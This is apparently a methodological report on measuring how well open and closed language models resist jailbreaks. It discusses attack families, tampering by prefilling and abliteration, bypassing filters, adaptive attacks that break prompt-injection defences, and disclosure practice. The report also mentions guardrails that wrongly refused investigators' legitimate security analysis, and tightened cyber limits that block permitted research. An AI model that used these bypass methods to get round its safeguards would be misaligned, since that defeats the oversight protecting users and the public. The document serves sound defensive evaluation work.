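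Each request came in three versions, stating a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. Changing the purpose from harm to research, with the same technical content, raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%. A tester who writes only openly malicious requests will therefore underestimate the models' baseline compliance. Compliance also varied by topic, with the models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning.

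In 15% of answers, the model warned or refused, then supplied the content anyway. Another 57% were full refusals, so a judge that looked only for refusal phrases might have reported a refusal rate of 72%. The researchers treat all their figures as lower bounds, because a real user would rephrase and try again. That is fair for any single model, but two of the 27 models had already had their safety training removed. If every model gave the same number of answers, excluding those two would raise the full refusal rate to about 61%.

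In the pilot, Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, were the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind, so there was no clean divide between open and closed models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that open and closed models had similar safety scores overall, with open models notably worse only on biological risks.

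iAfrica's report on Gray Swan's launch seems to contradict this. It summarised the results as showing that open models are generally more vulnerable to manipulation, but the figures behind that claim are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model processes for someone else. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These results matter to anyone building an agent that reads email, but a model can be weak against injected instructions and still refuse a harmful request from its user.

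Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests jailbreaks separately. Its chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt, in one message or over several, breaks the safeguards. The test items are private. Gray Swan also runs public contests. In its November 2026 contest, participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate was 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest model to break, and 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, so these rates depend heavily on who took part and where they spent their effort. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also grades.

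A deployer doesn't always want the model that refuses most. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models. The guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the investigators' analysis as an attack. A security team choosing a model would need to measure wrongful refusals alongside the ASR.

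### How much protection survives alteration

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. That is an overstatement for the hospital, whose visitors can't bypass them. It is much closer to the truth for someone running the model on their own hardware, so a test of that threat has to include changes to the model.

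The reason is that someone who holds the weights can use every prompt attack and many other methods as well, including gradient-based attacks and retraining. With the same requests and judge, the best results must therefore satisfy

ASR (best prompt attack) ≤ ASR (best attack of any tested kind) ≤ ASR (best attack that exists).

A test limited to prompts can measure only how often jailbreak prompts work. If the best jailbreak works on 20% of requests and a modified copy of the model answers 90%, then 20% understates what an attacker can get. The 90% is still a lower bound, because someone might find a better method, but the true rate can be at most 10 percentage points higher. In the 2026 terrorism pilot, the two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

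Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, mostly by making the model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that this approach assumes an attacker has to teach the model something new. Ordinary pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to draw it out. They tested two simple methods that involve no retraining, prefilling (starting the model's answer for it) and abliteration (removing its tendency to refuse). Across three sets of harmful requests, the ASR against the protected models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

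The range is wide, and 16% is not a total failure, but a defence that its designers tested only against retraining could look strong and still fail against a simpler attack. Prefilling falls between the hospital's question and the government's because it requires control over how the conversation reaches the model but no change to the weights. Anyone running the model at home has that control, but a visitor to the hospital's website doesn't, as long as the hospital's server assembles the conversation.

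A tampering test can also mislead if it uses a weak version of an attack. Retraining has many settings, and an attack that fails with some may work with others, so a single failed attempt proves little. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) therefore searches over the settings separately for each attack on each model. It covers 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. Current defences built into the safety tuning largely failed. Jailbreak-tuning, which retrains a model on requests in jailbreak form, was usually the most damaging attack.

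*TamperBench* measures general usefulness as well as safety, because tampering can damage a model. If a tampered model complies with every request but can no longer reason properly, its compliance rate overstates the threat it poses. Testing that model would also give a poor estimate of what a more careful attacker could achieve.

FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* combines willingness and knowledge in one figure. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as

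*E* = accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is *E* after someone removes the safeguards, minus *E* before.

Two hypothetical models both comply with 10% of requests as released and 95% once altered. The smaller one answers 40% of the biology questions correctly, so its *E* rises from 4% to 38%. The larger one answers 80% correctly, so its *E* rises from 8% to 76%. An ASR that measured only compliance would be the same for both, although the larger model's safety gap is twice as wide (68 points against 34). FAR.AI found that the safety gap also widened with size in Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models had more knowledge, and removing their safeguards, by retraining or by suppressing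 refusals, made that knowledge available.

The measure is rough. The biology questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that answers at random scores about 25%, and at 95% compliance its *E* would be about 24%. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. FAR.AI notes that its toolkit has only two ways of removing safeguards and uses small datasets, and that other data might give different results. The gap is therefore more useful for comparing related models than for estimating how dangerous any one of them is.

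### When the model lacks the knowledge

Safety tuning is meant to keep compliance with harmful requests low, but an attacker with the weights can usually raise it again. Developers can also try to keep the model's answers to those requests inaccurate by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists this filtering as one of the two main safeguards within the model itself, alongside training applied afterwards.

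A related approach lets the model learn the material but keeps it in a part the developer can remove before release. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked on the method with Anthropic, says dangerous knowledge removed this way stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. It also says one model built this way performed as well as several trained separately from scratch. If those results hold up, they would change the answer to the government's question, because prompts and the removal of refusals can't bring out knowledge the released model doesn't have. However, the results come from a press release by a company promoting its own technique, and the release doesn't give the amount of data or computation the simulated attackers had.

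Filtering helps most when the harm depends on specialised knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, as with some biological weapons. It does little against threatening messages or ordinary scams, which a model can write using skills it needs for innocent work. It also helps less if the attacker can put the missing documents in the prompt or give the model a search tool. A test of a filtered model should therefore include the tools and documents that a real attacker would have.

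Filtered models also need a different judge. HarmBench counts any clear attempt as a success, so a filtered model with its refusals removed could score close to 100% while giving useless instructions. A judge that rewards specific and convincing answers could also overrate the model, because incorrect answers can be detailed. Someone who knows the subject has to check whether the answers are correct, preferably by comparing them with those of a matching model trained without the filter.

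The tester should then try to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered model on increasing amounts of relevant material and checking its accuracy at each step. If a small collection of public papers is enough to restore it, filtering has only delayed the attacker. The released model offers protection that a prompt test can't measure if the attacker would need a large expert dataset and a lot of computation.

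## Testing closed frontier models

With a closed model, testers can't see most of the settings they could record for a downloaded one, so they have to infer which system produced each answer.

### What the tester cannot see

A closed model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a safety document for an October update to two models that kept their names. A tester who sent half the requests before that update and half after it would have logged two different targets under one model name. Developers can also change the filters around a model without changing the model. Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 should block, and warns that the filters may change in response to feedback and real-world use.

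Conversely, one model can be released under two names with different safeguards, so a jailbreak result for one is not a result for the other. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

The same model can also behave differently in a chat app than through an API, because the app may add a system prompt, memory of earlier chats, search tools and filters. Testers should use whichever one their claim is about, and shouldn't pool results from the two.

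Some services switch to a fallback model when a filter flags a request or the main model is overloaded. If the fallback gives a harmful answer, the service has failed, but the tester has learned nothing about the model they meant to test.

Users normally see at most a summary of a closed model's reasoning, so a judge can't grade harmful material that appears only in the full version. Attackers may still be able to recover that material. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal OpenAI test in which automated attacks to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so we can't tell from these figures which change helped.

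Testing a closed model can change how it responds. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An account that sends 500 jailbreaks in an afternoon is an obvious candidate for flagging, and its later requests may then face a stricter system than its earlier ones. An attack would then look weaker if it ran last than if it ran first. Sending the attacks in random order avoids favouring any one of them, but the results may still overstate how well the model resists an attacker with a fresh account.

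Rate limits spread the test over more days, which leaves more time for unannounced changes. A ban can end the test early, and if the tester was going through the list topic by topic, whole topics will be missing from the results.

A small control set helps detect changes to the service during testing. The tester picks 50 requests and sends them at the start, at intervals and at the end. If they get 15 harmful answers on the first day and 4 on the tenth, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the control set from a second account, with the developer's permission, can help show whether the service changed for everyone or only for the tester.

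### Separating refusals, blocks, fallbacks and errors

For every request, the tester should save the exact text sent, the complete raw response with any status codes, the time, the account, the interface and the settings. The tester should also record the model name requested and the name the service returned, if any. The tester then sorts each response into one of six groups.

| Outcome | Typical signs | Counting for the whole service | Counting for the named model |
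|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | An ordinary reply that the judge marks as harmful | Failure | Failure |
| Refusal or safe answer | Wording that fits the request; usual speed and length | Pass | Pass |
| Filter block | A fixed message, a special stop code or an answer that breaks off | Pass, unless harmful text got out first | Unknown |
| Fallback answer | A different model name, or a sudden change in speed, price or style | Judge it like any other answer | Leave out |
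| Technical error | A time-out, rate-limit notice or server fault | Rerun | Rerun |
| Unclear | An empty reply with no code, for example | Rerun, then report separately | Rerun, then report separately |

The signs aren't always conclusive. A filter's message can read just like a refusal by the model, so an outside tester may have to leave many responses in the last group.

Lumping the groups together can change the result considerably. Suppose a tester applies one attack to each of 200 requests and sends them to a closed service (the numbers are invented):

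| Outcome | Responses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The named model responded | 80 | 30 |
| A filter blocked the exchange | 60 | 0 |
| A fallback model responded | 20 | 2 |
| Technical error | 40 | none to judge |

A script that counts everything except a harmful answer as a pass gives a pass rate of 168 out of 200, or 84%. But 40 of those passes are requests that ended in errors, which the service never processed. Excluding them, the pass rate is 128 out of 160, or 80%.

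Rerunning the requests that returned errors is better than dropping them, because those requests may not be typical. For instance, long, heavily disguised requests are more likely to time out. If 16 of the 40 reruns produce harmful answers, the service's pass rate is 152 out of 200, or 76%, so the script's figure was 8 percentage points too high.

None of these percentages measures the named model alone. In the first run it responded to 80 requests and passed on 50, or 62.5%. That figure may be too low, because an input filter may have removed blatant requests that the model would have refused anyway, or too high, because an output filter may have removed harmful answers that the model had already written. If the model had handled the 80 blocked or diverted requests itself, its pass rate over all 160 could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%. An outside tester can't do much to narrow that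 range, but the developer can do so by switching the filters off.

### Testing under agreement with the developer

If the developer of this service agrees to help, it could disable the fallback and let the tester repeat the 200 requests with different filters running.

| Filters running | Harmful answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 45 | 77.5% |
| Input only | 60 | 70% |
| Output only | 70 | 65% |
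| Neither | 120 | 40% |

The model's own pass rate is 40%, far below the 62.5% estimated from the outside log. The filters had mostly blocked exchanges in which the model would have complied.

Removing the output filter adds 15 harmful answers, removing the input filter adds 25, and removing both adds 75. The combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate increases because the filters catch many of the same attacks, so removing only one understates its importance. Testers who can switch off the filters should always include a run with all of them off.

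Developers can offer other kinds of access too, and each answers a different question.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | What a member of the public could get on those dates | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack |
| Raised limits and no bans | How well the safeguards hold up against many more tries | How soon monitoring would have stopped a real attacker |
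| Filters off, singly and together | How much each filter and the model's own training contribute | How well attacks tuned against the full set of safeguards would do |
| Unrestricted version of the model | What the model could provide if every safeguard failed | Whether anyone could get past the safeguards |

The unrestricted version serves the same purpose as an abliterated copy of an open-weight model.

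The developer can also supply the harmful requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes such a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. Because the list came from OpenAI, it would be hard to argue that the requests were harmless. An independently written list would better test for harms the developer had overlooked.

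With agreed access, the developer sets the conditions, may restrict publication and might provide a version that differs from the one it later sells. It may also dispute the findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that developers listen to FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but contest how severe its findings are and don't guarantee that they will act on them. Ideally a product gets both kinds of test, with an outside test of the released version to confirm that the results from agreed access still apply.

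### How long expert attackers need

A fixed list of attacks may almost never succeed against the strongest closed products, so the UK institute has also measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and over 7 hours for the second.

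Davies called time a rough measure, and this comparison shows why. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included no search for a new method. If the second developer had only blocked that attack, the time would still have risen sharply. But Davies also said the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so the seven hours may understate how much harder the second model was to break.

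The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the kind of harm. The team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests that its developer had specifically protected against, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies thinks this helps explain why a new model can look robust in its developer's report while people on social media quickly post toxic answers from it. The report and the posts can both be accurate, and an average over the two kinds of request would describe neither kind very well.

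The latest models from some developers took around 30 minutes to break, while those from others took around 5 hours. Davies attributes improvements mainly to targeted investment, such as separate filters and extra robustness training. In a contest his institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

By the time of the December 2025 talk, the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. These times shouldn't be applied to late-2026 products or compared with another team's times. But they suggest that a tester who stops after an afternoon could easily mistake a safeguard that takes 7 hours to break for an unbreakable one.

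### Cisco's comparison of single messages and conversations

In May 2026, Cisco followed its study of open-weight models with *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a larger study of 15 closed models. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks. The models ranked very differently on the two tests, as the results for these nine show.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
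|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

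A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would prefer Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite did far better in the multi-turn tests. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results don't reliably predict how a model will hold up in conversation. They recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, which is true of eight of the 15 models.

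As in Cisco's open-weight study, the single-turn and multi-turn tests seem to have differed in more than the number of turns, and the Nova results are the clearest sign of this. A multi-turn attacker can open with the single-turn prompt and continue only if it fails, so with the same requests and judge, the best multi-turn attacker should do at least as well as a single-turn one. Yet the success rate against Nova Lite fell by more than half from the single-turn test to the multi-turn test, probably because Cisco chose its single-turn prompts partly for their past success. The single-turn prompts also included requests for profanity and specialised advice, which some models may not treat as reasons to refuse.

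The comparison between the two Grok settings is cleaner because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points, from about 88% to about 43%, so a result labeled only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could be either figure.

Small differences in rank mean much less. Eight of the models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%. With 466 attacks per model, each rate has a margin of error of around 3 points either way, and the margin would be wider if attacks on the same harmful aim tended to succeed or fail together.

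Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in these results too. Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's own testing process without rechecking them, and they give no figures on how well those labels agree with human graders. They describe the results as measurements of the base models rather than of finished products with added filters. Outside testers can leave out their own filters, but they can't easily confirm that the developer runs none behind the interface. A buyer shouldn't rely on the exact rates, but faulty labels alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite.

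### What developers report about their own models

Developers can test more thoroughly than outsiders because they know which safeguard was triggered and can run attacks without getting banned. But they also choose what to test and publish, so system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, are useful mainly when readers can tell which attacks were run on which configuration.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training of the model itself, which is only one layer of its safeguards.

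Results for GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reported that Sol's safeguards had held against its attacks, even though Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing a few days after FAR.AI's launch, mention a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. These results are compatible because OpenAI reported the model's refusals, while FAR.AI used low-cost automated methods to attack the product with its other safeguards in place. A more skilled attacker could still succeed where those methods failed.

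OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A good result shows that old fixes still work, but OpenAI has had time to train against those attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it also ran new automated attacks, which are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for static and multi-turn jailbreaks separately, and given what Cisco found, readers should keep them separate when comparing models.

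A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it disclosed that both had resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI responded by adjusting where the models refuse high-risk requests. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) adds that OpenAI also tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help. OpenAI acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. A tester comparing these versions should therefore include harmless security questions.

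Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers a single model released under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with two levels of safeguards. A reader who wants to compare Fable 5.1 with another public product needs the results measured with Fable's extra safeguards in place.

### Permission and private disclosure

Jailbreak tests can breach a closed model's terms of service even when the tester means well because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. They add that companies' safe-harbour promises not to pursue good-faith security researchers may not apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes those promises cover.

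Before starting, the tester should get written permission that covers the accounts, topics, number of requests, dates, and who may keep the harmful answers. Both sides should also agree on what the tester may publish, and when, before either knows the results.

They also need to agree on what counts as a failure. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. The filters should block all prohibited requests, such as building ransomware. For now, they should also block high-risk requests that have legitimate uses, such as developing exploits. The third group is lower-risk requests, such as scanning public systems. The filters allow many of these but block a large fraction as a safety margin. The fourth group is ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known bugs, which the filters should let through. An answer to a request in the third group isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak,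 and a block may only reflect how wide Anthropic has made the safety margin.

Disagreement over this line has already led to government action. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic later published categories under which finding vulnerabilities is low-risk if other widely available models can also find them, while the filters should block exploit writing. One test session can therefore contain both permitted answers and real failures, and a single success count would not separate them.

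Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that would make such disputes easier to settle. It scores how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they could discover it. A jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell software flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because ordinary scanners detect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a similar system, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The group is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft until then.

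Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the routes for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026 and found concrete routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 paid nothing, but it was open to anyone, required no non-disclosure agreement, and let researchers publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

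Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional stake in how this system works, but his complaint about missing routes is easy to check against each company's published rules. A tester should find the right contact before sending the first request. The private report should describe the method, the exact configuration, the dates and how often the attack worked. It should leave dangerous details out of any sample answers unless the developer has a secure way to receive them.

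The tester should also give the developer a set period to fix the problem before publishing a general account. In traditional software security, researchers commonly wait a few months and can warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons programmes may not allow such warnings. Anyone whose attacks might work on several companies' models should ask for permission to warn the other companies before signing.

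## Kinds of attack and what each one measures

Even a tester with full access to a model has to choose attacks carefully, because different attacks test for different weaknesses, and a model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another.

### Access, feedback, turns and authorship

Some attacks need the model's weights or word probabilities, while others need only text access, which also varies. Timm and colleagues list the parts of the input an attacker may be able to write, including the standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the current message and tool results. Someone using a developer's API can often write the earlier turns, including replies the model never gave.

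Attacks also differ in the feedback they use. Some use none, while others use the target's replies, a judge's scores, a filter's decision to block a message, or gradients.

The number of turns in an attack is separate from whether the attack reacts to the target's replies. *SEMA* (2026) trains a model to write a series of messages in advance, without seeing any of those replies. Finally, a person, a script or another model can write the attack. A model-written attack isn't necessarily reactive either, since the model may rewrite each request once and never see the target's reply.

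The table describes the main families. It leaves out retraining and abliteration, which change the model instead of its input.

| Family | How it works | Where it can run | What a success reveals | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Sends the request undisguised | Any target | The safeguards allow the request without any attack | Whether a disguise would work |
| Resampling | Sends the same input several times | Any target whose answers vary | The target refuses this input only some of the time | Whether more samples or a different input would work |
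| Rewording and disguise | Changes the story, language or format by a fixed recipe | Any target | The safeguards depend on how the request looks | Whether the model understood the disguise, and whether another would work |
| Long-context examples | Puts many invented examples of compliance before the request | Any target that accepts enough text; some versions need control of the history | Earlier text can outweigh safety tuning | Whether more or different examples would work |
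| Multi-turn escalation | Approaches the request in steps | Any target that holds a conversation | The safeguards miss an aim that emerges gradually | Whether another route would work |
| Attacker-model refinement | A second model rewrites the attack after each reply | Any target that allows repeated tries | An automated attacker can learn from refusals | Whether a better attacker model or a longer search would work |
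| Gradient search | Uses gradients to find text that makes compliance likelier | Models whose internals the tester can reach | Text that people would be unlikely to write can undo refusals | Whether the search got stuck, and whether ordinary language would work |
| Transfer | Develops an attack on one model and sends it to another | Any target, given a suitable source model | The two models share a weakness | Whether another source model or a direct search would work |

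### One model, several very different rates

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the family of attack. It tested 50 requests from HarmBench on four open-weight models and counted an attack as successful if a judge scored the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never complied with the plain requests. Encoding the requests succeeded less than 2.5% of the time on every model, while escalating conversations succeeded on 56% to 78% of requests. Handwritten jailbreaks from earlier work succeeded on 100% of requests with the small Qwen3-8B and 8% with gpt-oss-120B. The paper's own attack, which a model refined over up to 100 tries per request, succeeded on 90% of requests with gpt-oss-120B.

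Encodings succeeded less often than plain requests on Qwen3-8B, which complied with about a third of the plain requests. This suggests that the model couldn't always read the encoded text, or that it answered too poorly to count. A tester who ran only encodings would have concluded that all four models were nearly unbreakable. Timm and colleagues allowed only one such transformation per attack because chaining several tends to produce prompts that models can't parse.

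Safety training that protects a model against one kind of attack may not protect it against another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. With ten tries per request, the extra training cut the success rate of attacker-model refinement from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of a set of fixed disguises fell only from 86% to 83%. The success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. They attribute this rise to training on attacks written in natural language, which exposed the model to few of the odd strings that gradient search produces. Someone who tested with only one of these attacks could conclude that the training clearly helped, did almost nothing or did harm, depending on which attack they used.

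Resampling measures how often the same input succeeds. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten answers to every input. They averaged the judge's scores to measure an attack's strength, and used the highest score to measure its success. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. Someone who gets only one answer from this attack will usually fail, but someone who can keep asking will probably get what they want.

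### What conversations add

Cisco's tests did not show how much of the higher multi-turn success came from the conversation itself, and other comparisons have the same problem. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests over several turns, against defences that kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks in single digits. That comparison changes the attacker from automated to human as well as changing the number of turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that even between two automated multi-turn methods, the better result may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

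*MultiBreak* (2026) gives a somewhat fairer comparison because it uses the same harmful aims in single messages and conversations. It still found higher success rates in conversations, where messages that seem harmless individually can combine into an attack. Differences in prompt quality could explain some of the gap, since it used a separate attack generator for the single messages.

*ContextualJailbreak* tried to isolate the effect of format. Its attacks look like conversations, but the attacker invents all the earlier turns and the target answers only once. They are therefore closer to long-context examples than to real escalation, although they use one invented conversation instead of many examples. On gpt-oss-120B, none of the plain requests succeeded. The closing message alone succeeded on 48% of requests, presumably because it was already a reworded version of the request. Putting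 the invented conversation and the closing message into one long message raised the rate to 72%, and formatting the same material as separate turns raised it to 90%.

The paper concludes that the conversational format itself makes the attack stronger. That is plausible, but the search had selected attacks that worked in that format, which put the other two versions at a disadvantage. A search using only single messages might have narrowed the gap. For the hospital, the 72% is the more relevant figure because any visitor can paste a long message, but visitors don't have the access needed to write the assistant's earlier replies.

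### Static and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, a tester might prepare ten ways of asking for the secret password and send all ten, whatever the model replies. An adaptive attacker might notice that the model won't state the password but will confirm its length, and build the next message around that. The adaptive attacker is looking for weaknesses in this particular model, including ones nobody had listed beforehand.

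Timm and colleagues use the same distinction for their leaderboard. They count a fixed follow-up message as static, even though it comes after a reply, because the attacker would have sent it whatever the reply said. They call an attack dynamic, their word for adaptive, when it searches for something that works by repeatedly querying the live target or using its internals. They left dynamic attacks out of the first edition because running a search for every attack and every request would have cost too much. They note that static attacks tend to level off against the most robust targets, where adaptive attacks matter most.

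Attacks can adapt to different degrees. In attacker-model refinement, a model revises its prompts using the target's replies, but it may have no information about a filter behind those replies. A stronger attacker studies how the defence works and redesigns the search to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a convincing test of a defence needs this stronger attacker and a budget that isn't artificially small. Testers in computer security usually assume that the attacker knows the design.

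The attacks in their study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores the target's responses, and uses the most promising candidates to improve the next round. The team ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, with reinforcement learning (which trains the attacking model on its own successes), with a search that keeps and varies the best candidates, and with people working by hand. For each of 12 published defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it.

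| Defences | Threat | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RPO, an optimised instruction added to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers, further training of the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which change how the prompt presents trusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| StruQ and MetaSecAlign, further training | Prompt injection | Every case tested for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
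| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, separate filters | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard, a separate filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel and MELON, which use hidden checks | Prompt injection | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% with knowledge of its design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% once the attacker could search. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring system.

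Human attackers did even better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a contest that drew more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. Because the study pooled the participants' successes, this doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the search.

#### What the study shows about static tests

A low static ASR shows that the target resists the attacks in the test, but it is poor evidence that the target would resist others, especially if the designers trained the defence on similar examples. A high static ASR is much more informative. An attacker who can succeed with a fixed list doesn't need to adapt, so a high score shows that the target is weak.

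An adaptive test is harder to pass but has the same limitation. If the search fails, a better search might still succeed. In that case, as Nasr and colleagues point out, the evaluation has only failed to prove that the defence is broken.

The team tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection, so the study doesn't show that jailbreak defences in general fail more than 90% of the time. They wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They assumed large amounts of computation were available, and when attacking filters they gave the search the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user wouldn't normally see. They warn against using the rates to compare defences, because the tests followed different procedures.

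#### Does the result carry over to deployed products?

The main results come mostly from defences tested one at a time, whereas a leading closed product may combine a safety-tuned model, several filters and account monitoring. Nasr and colleagues say that adding more filters didn't solve the underlying problem, but a combination of research filters is still very different from a commercial service that can ban an attacker.

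*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer kind of layered defence. One filter checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to disguise a harmful exchange by splitting it up. Checks that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to more compute-intensive ones. Other checks monitor the model's internal activity. The paper claims robust protection against universal jailbreaks at a running cost that suits a commercial product. The developers assessed the system themselves, so outside tests carry more weight.

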